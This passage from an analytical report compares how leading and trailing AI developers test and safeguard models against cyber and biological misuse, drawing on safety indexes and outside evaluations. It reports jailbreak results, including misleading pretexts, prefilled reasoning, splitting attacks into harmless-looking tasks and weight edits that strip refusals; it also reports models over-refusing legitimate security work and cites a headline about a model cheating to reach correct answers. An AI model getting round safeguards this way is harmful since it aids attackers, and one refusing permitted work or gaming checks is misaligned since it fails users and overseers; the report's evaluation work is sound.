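The 96% figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attack has worked. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 12 attempts at each of its hacking challenges, and Meta reported results for up to 30 attempts on a similar test. The appendix lists xAI only as having tested a version without safeguards. Grok 4.1's published scores may therefore understate its capabilities.

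### What Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral left out

Z.ai told the institute that it released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety tests, but it did not describe the tests. In its technical report, Z.ai said GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark on finding weaknesses in real software. It presented the score as evidence of the model's usefulness to users and did not discuss how attackers could use the model.

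Z.ai disclosed even less about its next major release. CAISI found that the company reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, safeguards, or agent security (a model's resistance to hostile instructions hidden in the emails and documents it reads). Z.ai published coding results and claimed that the model's ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Claude Opus 4.8's. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, so people worried about misuse most needed the results that Z.ai left out.

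The institute found no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3, although DeepSeek published its own results on ordinary benchmarks. Reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about how often its models behave in unintended ways, which is a separate risk from people misusing them.

Moonshot AI isn't in the index, so there is no comparable grade for the developer of Kimi K3, a stronger model than GLM-5.2 at attacking networks. The institute chose companies mainly from the 11 April 2026 Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by capability, and also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

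Payments for finding flaws follow a similar pattern. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which works on many dangerous questions. Between April and June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws and abuse problems in its AI products. Meta pays up to $30,000 but, according to the appendix, only for privacy and security problems, such as extracting the model's training data. xAI's programme explicitly excludes model behaviour, so it would not pay for a way to get weapons advice out of Grok. The institute found no public programme at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

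### Tests that the leaders skip too

No company in the index, including the leaders, reported an uplift trial on the model it was graded on, which is a serious gap.

The leaders have at least taken part in such trials with earlier models. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts tried to work out the steps needed to reconstruct a difficult virus. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped fund a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did laboratory work with help from models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with only the internet. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since it released GPT-5. The appendix lists no trial of any kind by a follower.

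None of the nine companies paid an independent expert to check its safety tests and the conclusions it drew from them. Outside testing before release is a weaker check, because the testers run their own tests and do not usually audit the company's. The testers also depend on the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer to pay their testers, although they say that payment never depends on the findings, and both make the final decision about what appears in their own model reports. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own frameworks.

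These shared failings narrow the gap between leaders and followers. For two of the six risk-assessment indicators, uplift trials and independent review, no developer has shown evidence of either for its current model. The gap comes from the other four: capability tests, elicitation, outside testing and payments for finding flaws.

### Safety frameworks

Each of the three leaders has published a safety framework, as have Meta and xAI. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have not. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- rather than an F because both have dedicated safety teams.

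A developer doesn't need to be near the frontier to write a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. The list included the three leaders and nine other companies: Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. It did not include Moonshot.

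A company may have a framework without using it. Meta compared its test results with the thresholds in its framework, found that one had been crossed, and added safeguards. xAI's framework contains thresholds but doesn't name anyone with the authority to act on them, and Grok 4.1's model card doesn't state whether the model crossed any. One reviewer called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

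Reviewers praised Meta's framework for its threat modelling but judged it inadequate on biological and chemical risks. They criticised Meta for keeping some thresholds secret, and found that Meta and the three leaders had weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

Followers' disclosure can improve quickly, but the gains do not always last. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that, of seven companies, only the three leaders reported substantial testing for large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. By December, xAI and Z.ai had shared more about how they assess risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025). Meta has since published its long report on Muse Spark. But xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, the first it had missed, and Z.ai published no safety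 results with GLM-5.2.

### How much of the gap is only silence?

This evidence could overstate how much companies' practices differ. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. A developer that tested its model carefully and published nothing would get the same F as one that never tested. The institute also has to assume that companies' own reports are true, which could make the leaders look better than they are.

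How much one can infer from silence depends on how often companies that do test also publish. Suppose that half of all developers test for dangerous capabilities, and that a share d of those publish the results. The probability that a silent developer did not test is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d)) = 1/(2 − d).

In a hypothetical case where half of companies test and 80% of those publish their results, a company that publishes nothing has an 83% chance of not having tested. If only 20% publish, the chance is 56%, barely above the 50% for all companies. Publishing nothing can therefore be stronger evidence of not testing in one country than in another.

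In the United States, a developer that assesses its models' risks is probably likely to publish the results. California's transparency law requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and leading developers have made long safety reports normal. An American company with good results would therefore have strong reasons to publish them.

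In China, d is probably lower, because companies answer mainly to regulators. National rules require them to register algorithms, label AI-generated content and carry out security assessments before launching a service. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, or get its service suspended. The Future of Life Institute reported in the December 2025 edition that these rules give Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies on some indicators. An index that scores companies on their voluntary public policies can miss work they do for regulators.

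This objection is reasonable for the F grades for public frameworks, but much less so for the missing tests for weapons and cyberattacks. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or specifies how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but its detailed testing requirements focus only on cyberattacks. A company could follow every binding national rule without ever checking whether its model helps people make a pathogen. Chinese regulation also can't explain why Mistral, a French company, finished last.

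The survey may also bias the scores. All three leaders answered it, along with Meta and Z.ai, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Answering is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit there. But the effect on risk assessment looks small. Most of the evidence on the leaders' tests comes from public documents, and Z.ai answered the survey and still got an F. Its overall score was also almost the same as Alibaba's, which did not answer.

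The grades also depend on the judgement of seven experts. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can see how much they disagreed, and a difference of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba means nothing. The institute is also not neutral in the wider debate. Axios quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which has little to do with how carefully it tests its current models.

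The index is also inconsistent. Its summary credits Meta with a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks, but its appendix describes one limited to privacy and security. It also says that only OpenAI disclosed whether outside tests came before or after wide internal use, but the appendix gives that information for Meta too. These inconsistencies affect how to grade Meta, but not whether it published more than DeepSeek or Mistral.

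Some companies could object that the criteria suit large developers of closed, general-purpose models. This objection is reasonable for some indicators, such as the one on disclosing the hidden instructions that a hosted model receives before each conversation, but it is a weak excuse for skipping capability tests. Publishing weights is irreversible, so an open developer has more reason than a closed one to find out beforehand what its model can do.

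The strongest evidence comes from known practices rather than missing disclosures. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. xAI's rules exclude dangerous model behaviour from its bug bounty. Four of the followers have no public bug bounty at all, which can't be just a gap in disclosure because a public bounty has to be advertised to attract outsiders. On these points, most followers do less than the leaders.

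The evidence doesn't show how much DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral tests in private. Private testing could still lead a company to delay a release or train its model to refuse more requests, but it doesn't help anyone else decide how to use the model safely. A business that downloads GLM-5.2 and offers it to its own customers becomes responsible for the safeguards around the model, and Z.ai has published no safety results to help it choose them. The business has to test the model itself or rely on tests by outsiders such as CAISI.

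## How well do followers' safeguards hold up in outside tests?

A company can publish nothing about its safety work and still release a model that refuses dangerous requests, so testing the models themselves is useful. The most detailed public test of a follower's safeguards is CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model's safeguards worked well against some kinds of request and did nothing against others.

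### What GLM-5.2 refused

| What CAISI asked for | Size of the test | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a cyberattack, with the malicious purpose stated | 30 single messages | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| A working exploit for a known software flaw, with no malicious purpose stated | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Refused none |
| Answers to sensitive biology questions | Not stated | Answered more often than the US models, less often than the other Chinese models |

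The 30 cyber requests covered planning attacks, writing attack code, sabotage and getting past common defences. CAISI gave each one an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose because a lot of security work is legitimate, and someone who asks for attack code may have been hired to test the target network. Automated graders counted how often the model complied fully.

CAISI then repeated the test with jailbreaks, trying 30 public ones on each model and keeping whichever worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed. CAISI measured detail separately because a vague answer is of little use to an attacker.

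In the exploit tasks, by contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused to continue. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers did not intend. In each task, the model received a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and had to build the most powerful exploit it could. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused.

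Ten tasks are a small sample. If a model refused a share r of such tasks at random, the probability of seeing no refusals in ten would be

(1 − r)¹⁰,

which falls to 5% when r is about 26%. On those numbers alone, GLM-5.2 could in fact refuse up to a quarter of similar tasks. But a refusal could have come at any point in hundreds of messages, and later tests by other organisations point the same way.

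Only the American models ran with their outer safeguards, so the gap between them and GLM-5.2 on biology could come from their classifiers, better refusal training, or both. The comparison with other Chinese models is fairer because CAISI also ran DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models without added safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the sensitive questions than those models and seemed harder to jailbreak. Z.ai has therefore probably done more effective refusal training than DeepSeek and Moonshot, though it has published nothing about that training.

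### Why SaferAI saw no refusals at all

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, judged the same model more harshly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

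SaferAI's and CAISI's results differ mostly because the two used different kinds of tasks. On cyber the results hardly differ, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse CAISI's exploit tasks either. The model refused requests that were explicitly criminal but complied with those that were only technically difficult. SaferAI's tasks seem to have been the technical kind.

The two organisations probably asked different biology questions. CAISI selected its questions for their sensitivity, while a dual-use task is one that a legitimate researcher might also want done. Differences in scoring may also matter. CAISI's compliance rate counts only answers its graders judged fully compliant, so a vague or partial answer lowers the rate even though it isn't a refusal. A tester who counts only outright refusals would count the same answer as compliance.

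How each organisation ran the model does not explain the difference. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, and it warned that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results, especially on safeguards. If SaferAI used that service, any filters there should have produced more refusals than CAISI saw, yet SaferAI saw none. That would suggest the service has no filter that reacts to this kind of task.

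Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, support this explanation. Anthropic varied how it presented its requests and published the results in September. According to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, a Swedish news report, the model refused plainly harmful requests but complied in 64% of cases when a request came with a misleading explanation. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open models, so its figure deserves some caution. Still, the pattern matches what CAISI, which sells no models, found in GLM-5.2.

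Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Irregular used the weights as Z.ai released them, without any changes to weaken the model's refusals.

Z.ai had postponed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The released model still does not refuse offensive tasks, and Z.ai may not have wanted it to. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company presented GLM-5.3 as a gift to people who defend computer systems, and they need a model that can find and exploit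 flaws.

Any developer would find this line hard to draw. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads the research non-profit FAR.AI, says that developers can refuse many harmless biology questions to be on the safe side. He says they cannot do the same in cyber, because malicious software is written much like ordinary system software and AI companies earn their revenue from programming.

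GLM-5.2's refusals therefore protect against people who state their intentions, which is useful because some would-be attackers are careless or unskilled. They do little against someone who knows enough to break an attack into technical tasks and ask for them one at a time.

### Moonshot and DeepSeek

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. Their assessment covers only cyber and gives no count of refusals. They ran the American models without outer safeguards, so the results do not show how much more often those models would have refused.

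The two institutes first published their findings on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They may therefore have accessed Kimi K3 through a service that Moonshot still controlled. If so, any safeguards Moonshot ran there did not intervene either.

An unprotected model's usefulness to an attacker depends on its ability, and Kimi K3's was uneven. It completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, with no one defending it, in one of ten attempts. But on the 41 flaws in the exploit benchmark, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

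Followers soon passed that limit. In Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic and the two institutes may have run the benchmark differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, a follower's model that failed to refuse gave an attacker much more help in September than in July.

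AISI says safeguards barely interfered with its cyber tests of recent open models, though DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. AISI could still finish the tests because the refusals were inconsistent. It did not use DeepSeek's or Z.ai's own services, so its results, like CAISI's, are weak evidence of what safeguards users of the companies' apps would encounter.

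### Comparisons across developers

These close examinations cover three Chinese developers. For Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, the outside evidence comes mainly from broader and shallower comparisons.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores nine developers' models on existing sets of test questions. One set contains requests for detailed, practical help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another contains requests for offensive cyber capabilities, with ratings from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. The table shows the overall scores beside the risk-assessment grades from the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which depend largely on what companies disclose.

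| Developer | Dashboard score | Risk-assessment grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | C+ |
| xAI | 59.6 | D- |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | F |
| Google | 50.9 | C+ |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | F |
| Meta | 33.9 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | F |
| Mistral | 17.9 | F |

The companies rank similarly in both columns at the top and bottom, but not in the middle. Meta publishes more about its safety tests than any other follower but scores below Alibaba in outside testing. Z.ai got an F for risk assessment but scores above Google in outside testing.

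However, the dashboard is only a rough guide to misuse prevention, because its overall score also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the dashboard tests by asking a model whether it wants power or would side with other AI systems against people. Z.ai's good position may also partly reflect how the questions are worded. GLM-5.2 did best when CAISI asked for harmful help outright, and it would have the same advantage on a set of direct requests for attack code.

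Some earlier evidence is more favorable to followers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of results from a monitoring project, found that open-weight models were roughly as safe as closed ones. Risks from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models in cyber, biology and chemistry rose early in the year it covered, then fell. But it found that the GPT and Claude families kept their risks consistently low in every area. Comparing open with closed models sets followers against a mixed group that includes xAI's Grok, so the comparison can show no difference even when the best closed models are much safer.

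Grok's safeguards were among the weaker ones for closed models in July 2026. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ran identical tests on several models and estimated that defeating the safeguards would cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Google, one of the three leaders, therefore did about as badly as xAI, a follower.

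### Chemical and biological misuse

A single score can hide large differences between subjects. Gleave says that Grok and Gemini hold up notably well on biology but much less well on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and on explosives. He says this is partly because companies started with biology and made their voluntary commitments there, and because safeguards take about a year of revision before they are ready for use. If he is right, xAI can build decent safeguards but has not yet extended them to every danger.

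Most models' safeguards seem to fail on chemistry questions that also have an innocent use. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). Existing tests mostly use openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem's questions could come from an ordinary chemist or from someone making a weapon.

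Scale AI ran about 30 models on it. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern. FedScoop does not break down the results by developer, so its report does not show whether followers do worse. The results do suggest that GLM-5.2's trouble with requests that lack a stated motive is common.

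Gray Swan, a startup that launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, the news site iAfrica reported. The finding is general, with no ranking of companies. Gray Swan also sells safeguards, so it benefits when tests expose weak ones, although it says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls their conclusions.

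If the finding is right, tests that send each dangerous question only once will overstate how well a model resists a persistent user. The error is probably largest for models run on private computers, where no account review can catch such a user.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on most of these tests, but refusals harm some legitimate users. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, was investigating an ongoing break-in involving OpenAI's models. It used GLM-5.2, which had weaker safeguards, because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests.

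When SaferAI used Claude Opus 4.7, the model refused tasks that resemble the daily work of security teams, so refusals meant to prevent misuse may also block legitimate work. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, and the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model.

Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of its more than a thousand harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. Each model gets two scores, one for harmful answers and one for refusing the harmless prompts. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of the harmful prompts, but one refuses 2% of the harmless prompts and the other 40%. A test with only harmful prompts would give them the same score, even though the first has better safeguards.

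Paired prompts still don't show how many harmless requests a model would refuse for each malicious one it stops in ordinary use, where malicious requests are rare. Suppose a hosted model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its safeguards stop 95 of those and wrongly refuse 0.05% of the rest. They would then refuse about 5,000 harmless requests, and less than 2% of all refusals would be of malicious requests. A company might accept that many wrongful refusals to prevent help with a pathogen, but not to prevent help with a minor fraud.

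CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 did not measure wrongful refusals, so the results don't show whether Z.ai's permissive approach to exploit development is carelessness or a deliberate choice to favour defenders.

### Altered weights and changing services

CAISI's refusal rates apply only to an unmodified copy of GLM-5.2. Anthropic also tested a copy of GLM-5.3 after its researchers had changed the weights to weaken the refusals, and Kumari reports that this copy could still do most of its normal work. Only one person needs the skill to make such a copy, because others can then download it. Z.ai acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights are public.

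Z.ai's lead over other Chinese developers on biology refusals therefore provides less protection than it appears to. It helps with casual users and with businesses that host the model unaltered, but it would not hold back a determined group with the computers to run its own copy.

CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 will stay true of the downloaded file, but companies can change the safeguards on hosted models at any time. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that tracks how models respond to risky biology questions, reports in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that scores shift from one day to the next. It takes this as evidence that companies keep adjusting the safeguards around their models. A July result for Grok or Gemini could be out of date by August, with the safeguards either stronger or weaker.

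### From refusals to real misuse

None of these tests measures harm. The number of successful attacks that a model makes possible is roughly

N × a × u,

where N is the number of people who try to misuse it, a is the chance that it helps them, and u is the chance that its help turns a failed attack into a successful one. Outside tests of safeguards estimate only a, and only for the requests that the testers chose.

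The other two numbers could be large or small. CAISI scored its biology answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so some of GLM-5.2's detailed answers may have been wrong. On DualChem, models were right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds. Someone following a wrong answer may waste months. In cyber, u is easier to study because an exploit either works or does not, but the simulated networks have no defenders or alarms.

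FAR.AI's dollar figures have a similar limit. They estimate how much an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools would spend to find a reliable way past the safeguards, and a skilled attacker could do better than those tools. FAR.AI also notes that such an attack might not sell for that much. The figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound because FAR.AI found no reliable attack on either.

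Refusal tests also leave out account reviews and bans, so they may understate how well hosted models are protected. Followers' open-weight models have no further safeguards, except any that the businesses hosting them choose to add.

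## Does being behind explain the gap?

The leaders did better than every follower in the AI Safety Index, but being behind is only one difference between the two groups. Followers are more likely to release open weights, some are very small, and four of the six are based outside the United States. Their managers may also worry less about misuse.

The table lists these differences for the nine companies. Most of the capability figures are Epoch AI's scores from late May 2026, but DeepSeek's is CAISI's estimate and xAI's comes from the Artificial Analysis index. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) that Grok 4.6 scored 61 points on that index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points below Claude Opus 5. The number in brackets in the last column is the average grade for risk assessment and safety frameworks, the two domains closest to misuse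 prevention.

| Company | Capability | Best models | Country | Revenue in 2025 | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 156 | Closed | US | Several billion dollars | 2.66 (2.50) |
| OpenAI | 158 | Closed | US | Over $20 billion, annualised | 2.28 (2.30) |
| Google DeepMind | 157 | Closed | US-owned, based in UK | Over $100 billion, whole group | 2.01 (2.15) |
| Meta | 155 | Closed | US | Over $100 billion, whole group | 1.32 (1.50) |
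| Z.ai | 150 | Open | China | $105 million | 0.88 (0.35) |
| Alibaba | 150 | Partly open | China | Over $100 billion, whole group | 0.87 (0.35) |
| xAI | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol in August | Closed | US | Not known | 0.65 (0.85) |
| DeepSeek | About eight months behind in May | Open | China | Not known | 0.47 (0) |
| Mistral | Not measured | Partly open | France | Not known | 0.33 (0) |

If capability had no connection with safety scores, there would be only a 1 in 84 chance of the three most capable companies having the top three safety scores. The connection is probably real, but data from nine companies isn't enough to establish what causes it. The five American-owned companies are also the five that keep their best models closed, and they are probably the five most capable. Lag, country and release policy therefore divide the companies in almost the same way, so a statistical analysis couldn't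 separate their effects.

The companies furthest behind are also an unrepresentative sample of those that trail the frontier, because of how they were chosen. The Future of Life Institute wanted each region represented, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition although DeepSeek had no model in the leaderboard's top ten. Other companies, such as Cohere, Naver and G42, have published safety frameworks without ever making a leading model.

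Nine cases can still rule out simple claims. For example, a single large, careless company is enough to show that size alone doesn't determine how careful a company is.

### Company size

Z.ai and Alibaba are the best pair for judging the effect of company size. Both are Chinese companies that release open weights, and Epoch AI gave their best models the same score in May. Alibaba's revenue is roughly a thousand times Z.ai's, yet their safety scores differ by 0.01 and their grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are identical. The fixed costs of a safety programme would be a serious burden for Z.ai, but they can't explain why Alibaba doesn't do more.

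The top scores do not fit this explanation either. Anthropic has the highest score and a small fraction of Google's or Meta's revenue. Size may still limit what the smallest developers can do. Z.ai might well do more if it had Alibaba's money, but nothing in the index suggests that money alone would be enough.

### What Chinese and European rules ask for

Chinese developers work under stricter content rules than American ones, but Graham Webster of Stanford University says those rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse, The Next Web reported in the summer of 2026. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, ban content that incites subversion of the state or damages national unity and social stability. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little to restrict someone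 abroad who downloads a model's weights.

In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no binding national rule on frontier risks. Yet the existing rules seem to have raised the scores of the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which the institute says largely reflect the regulations around them. It criticises all three for leaving their strategy on the most extreme risks up to the government.

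A developer's country also affects whether it releases its model weights. The Next Web notes that Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI, so a Chinese developer that publishes its weights is following official encouragement as well as its own commercial interest. This makes it even harder to tell whether the developer's country or its open release explains the gap.

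The Chinese companies differ from one another, though. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. DeepSeek and Moonshot faced the same national rules as Z.ai, so the difference must come from the companies.

Mistral finished last even though it is based in the European Union, which has gone further than most governments in regulating AI. This is good evidence that a strict home government doesn't guarantee a careful company. It is weaker evidence about whether European law works, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and described the EU's compliance deadlines as still approaching. The EU's rules also cover American companies that sell there, so Mistral had no extra duties compared with OpenAI or Google.

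Mistral fits several other explanations, since it is probably far behind and publishes some of its weights. But reviewers also found that its leadership consistently plays down frontier risk and at times dismisses it. The company doesn't seem to lack the technical skill for safety work, since in summer 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small classifier that the company says matches models seven times its size.

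### Closed models and the cases of Meta, xAI and Google

xAI is a problem for almost every explanation. It is American, it keeps its flagship models closed, and by August 2026 its best model was close to the leaders' on at least one index. A company that can afford to train such a model can afford to hire biologists. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment.

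xAI may be further behind the frontier than its Artificial Analysis index score suggests. The index gave GLM-5.3 60 points, only one fewer than Grok 4.6, although AISI had put GLM-5.3's predecessor four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber. Even if xAI is further behind, Meta is also a follower, and it averaged 1.50 on the two misuse-related domains, compared with xAI's 0.85.

Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose two places and xAI fell three. Both companies were American throughout, and Meta was already very large, so nationality can't explain either change and size can't explain Meta's rise.

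The companies changed less than their ranks suggest. Meta's overall grade rose only from D to D+, and it gained places partly because several rivals' grades fell. xAI fell from D to F after the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to its current-harms domain, which xAI failed. If xAI had received a C- there, as Z.ai and Alibaba did, its overall score would have been up to 0.28 points (1.7/6) higher, about level with theirs.

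Meta changed several things at once with Muse Spark. The model is closed, whereas Meta's earlier Llama models had open weights, and it scored within a few points of the best models. Meta also ran more internal and external tests and described the threats it considered in more detail. The timing fits both the idea that developers become careful as they approach the frontier and the idea that closed developers are more careful. Reviewers also noted that Meta had started to engage with frontier risks, which could mean that its managers had changed their minds. One company's history isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

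Google's example shows that a strong position doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. The company is rich and close to the frontier, keeps its models closed, has a safety framework and received a C+ for risk assessment. Yet FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro, as it did in Grok 4.5, a follower's model. Part of the reason may be that Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before Claude Fable 5, which did much better, and Google may have thought a weaker model needed less protection.

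Leadership's choice seems to explain xAI best, but this explanation can be made to fit any result. Executives' public statements don't settle the matter, because the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how the companies behaved. The leading developers' capability and caution may also have a common cause. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had founders who expected very powerful AI and worried about it, which could have led them both to start early and to take safety seriously. If so, a follower that caught up would not necessarily become more careful.

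### GLM-5.3's delayed release

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the best example of what a follower does as it catches up. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. The results of its own tests, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters and nobody had independently verified, gave it a reason to be careful.

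| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming software flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. By these figures, GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them.

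Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's base model. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai must have expected some improvement, because Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. The larger gain was in exploiting them, with the ExploitBench score rising from 24.4% to 54.4%.

During the delay, only selected partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

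Z.ai then released the weights, on time or slightly early. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the release to the evening of 28 August. The Italian technology firm noze's *GLM-5.3* dates it to 25 August.

It is much less clear what the safety testing changed. The model card describes Z.ai's capability tests in detail, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach, but contains no safety-test results. It also repeats the cyber scores from the announcement. If Z.ai removed any hacking ability during those two weeks, it did not publish new figures showing the change.

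The licence is one visible precaution. GLM-5.2 had a standard licence with almost no conditions. GLM-5.3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve months to pass a security review, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. This could push a few very large cloud companies to add safeguards, but it does nothing about smaller hosting companies or a criminal group running its own copy.

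Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, without that condition. DeepLearning.AI reported that Flash's weights were already out while the main model's were still due. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the main model about 94,000 times, according to noze. In Anthropic's later tests, Flash chained together exploits for known bugs for $20.40, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

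Those tests are also the best evidence on the safeguards that remained after the release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, with a misleading explanation the least effective. Writing the start of the model's reasoning, which the model then continued, worked 92% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. After the researchers altered the weights to weaken refusals, GLM-5.3 refused 6% of harmful requests.

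In Z.ai's favour, the researchers also found that the released model refused harmful requests made without any tricks about as often as Anthropic's own models did. The two weeks may have contributed, but no public test compares GLM-5.3 before and after them.

### How much is left for lag

A defender of followers could say that they are simply at an earlier stage. Anthropic had no bioweapons classifiers either until its models approached a dangerous level, so it would be fairer to compare a follower's precautions today with a leader's when its models were equally capable.

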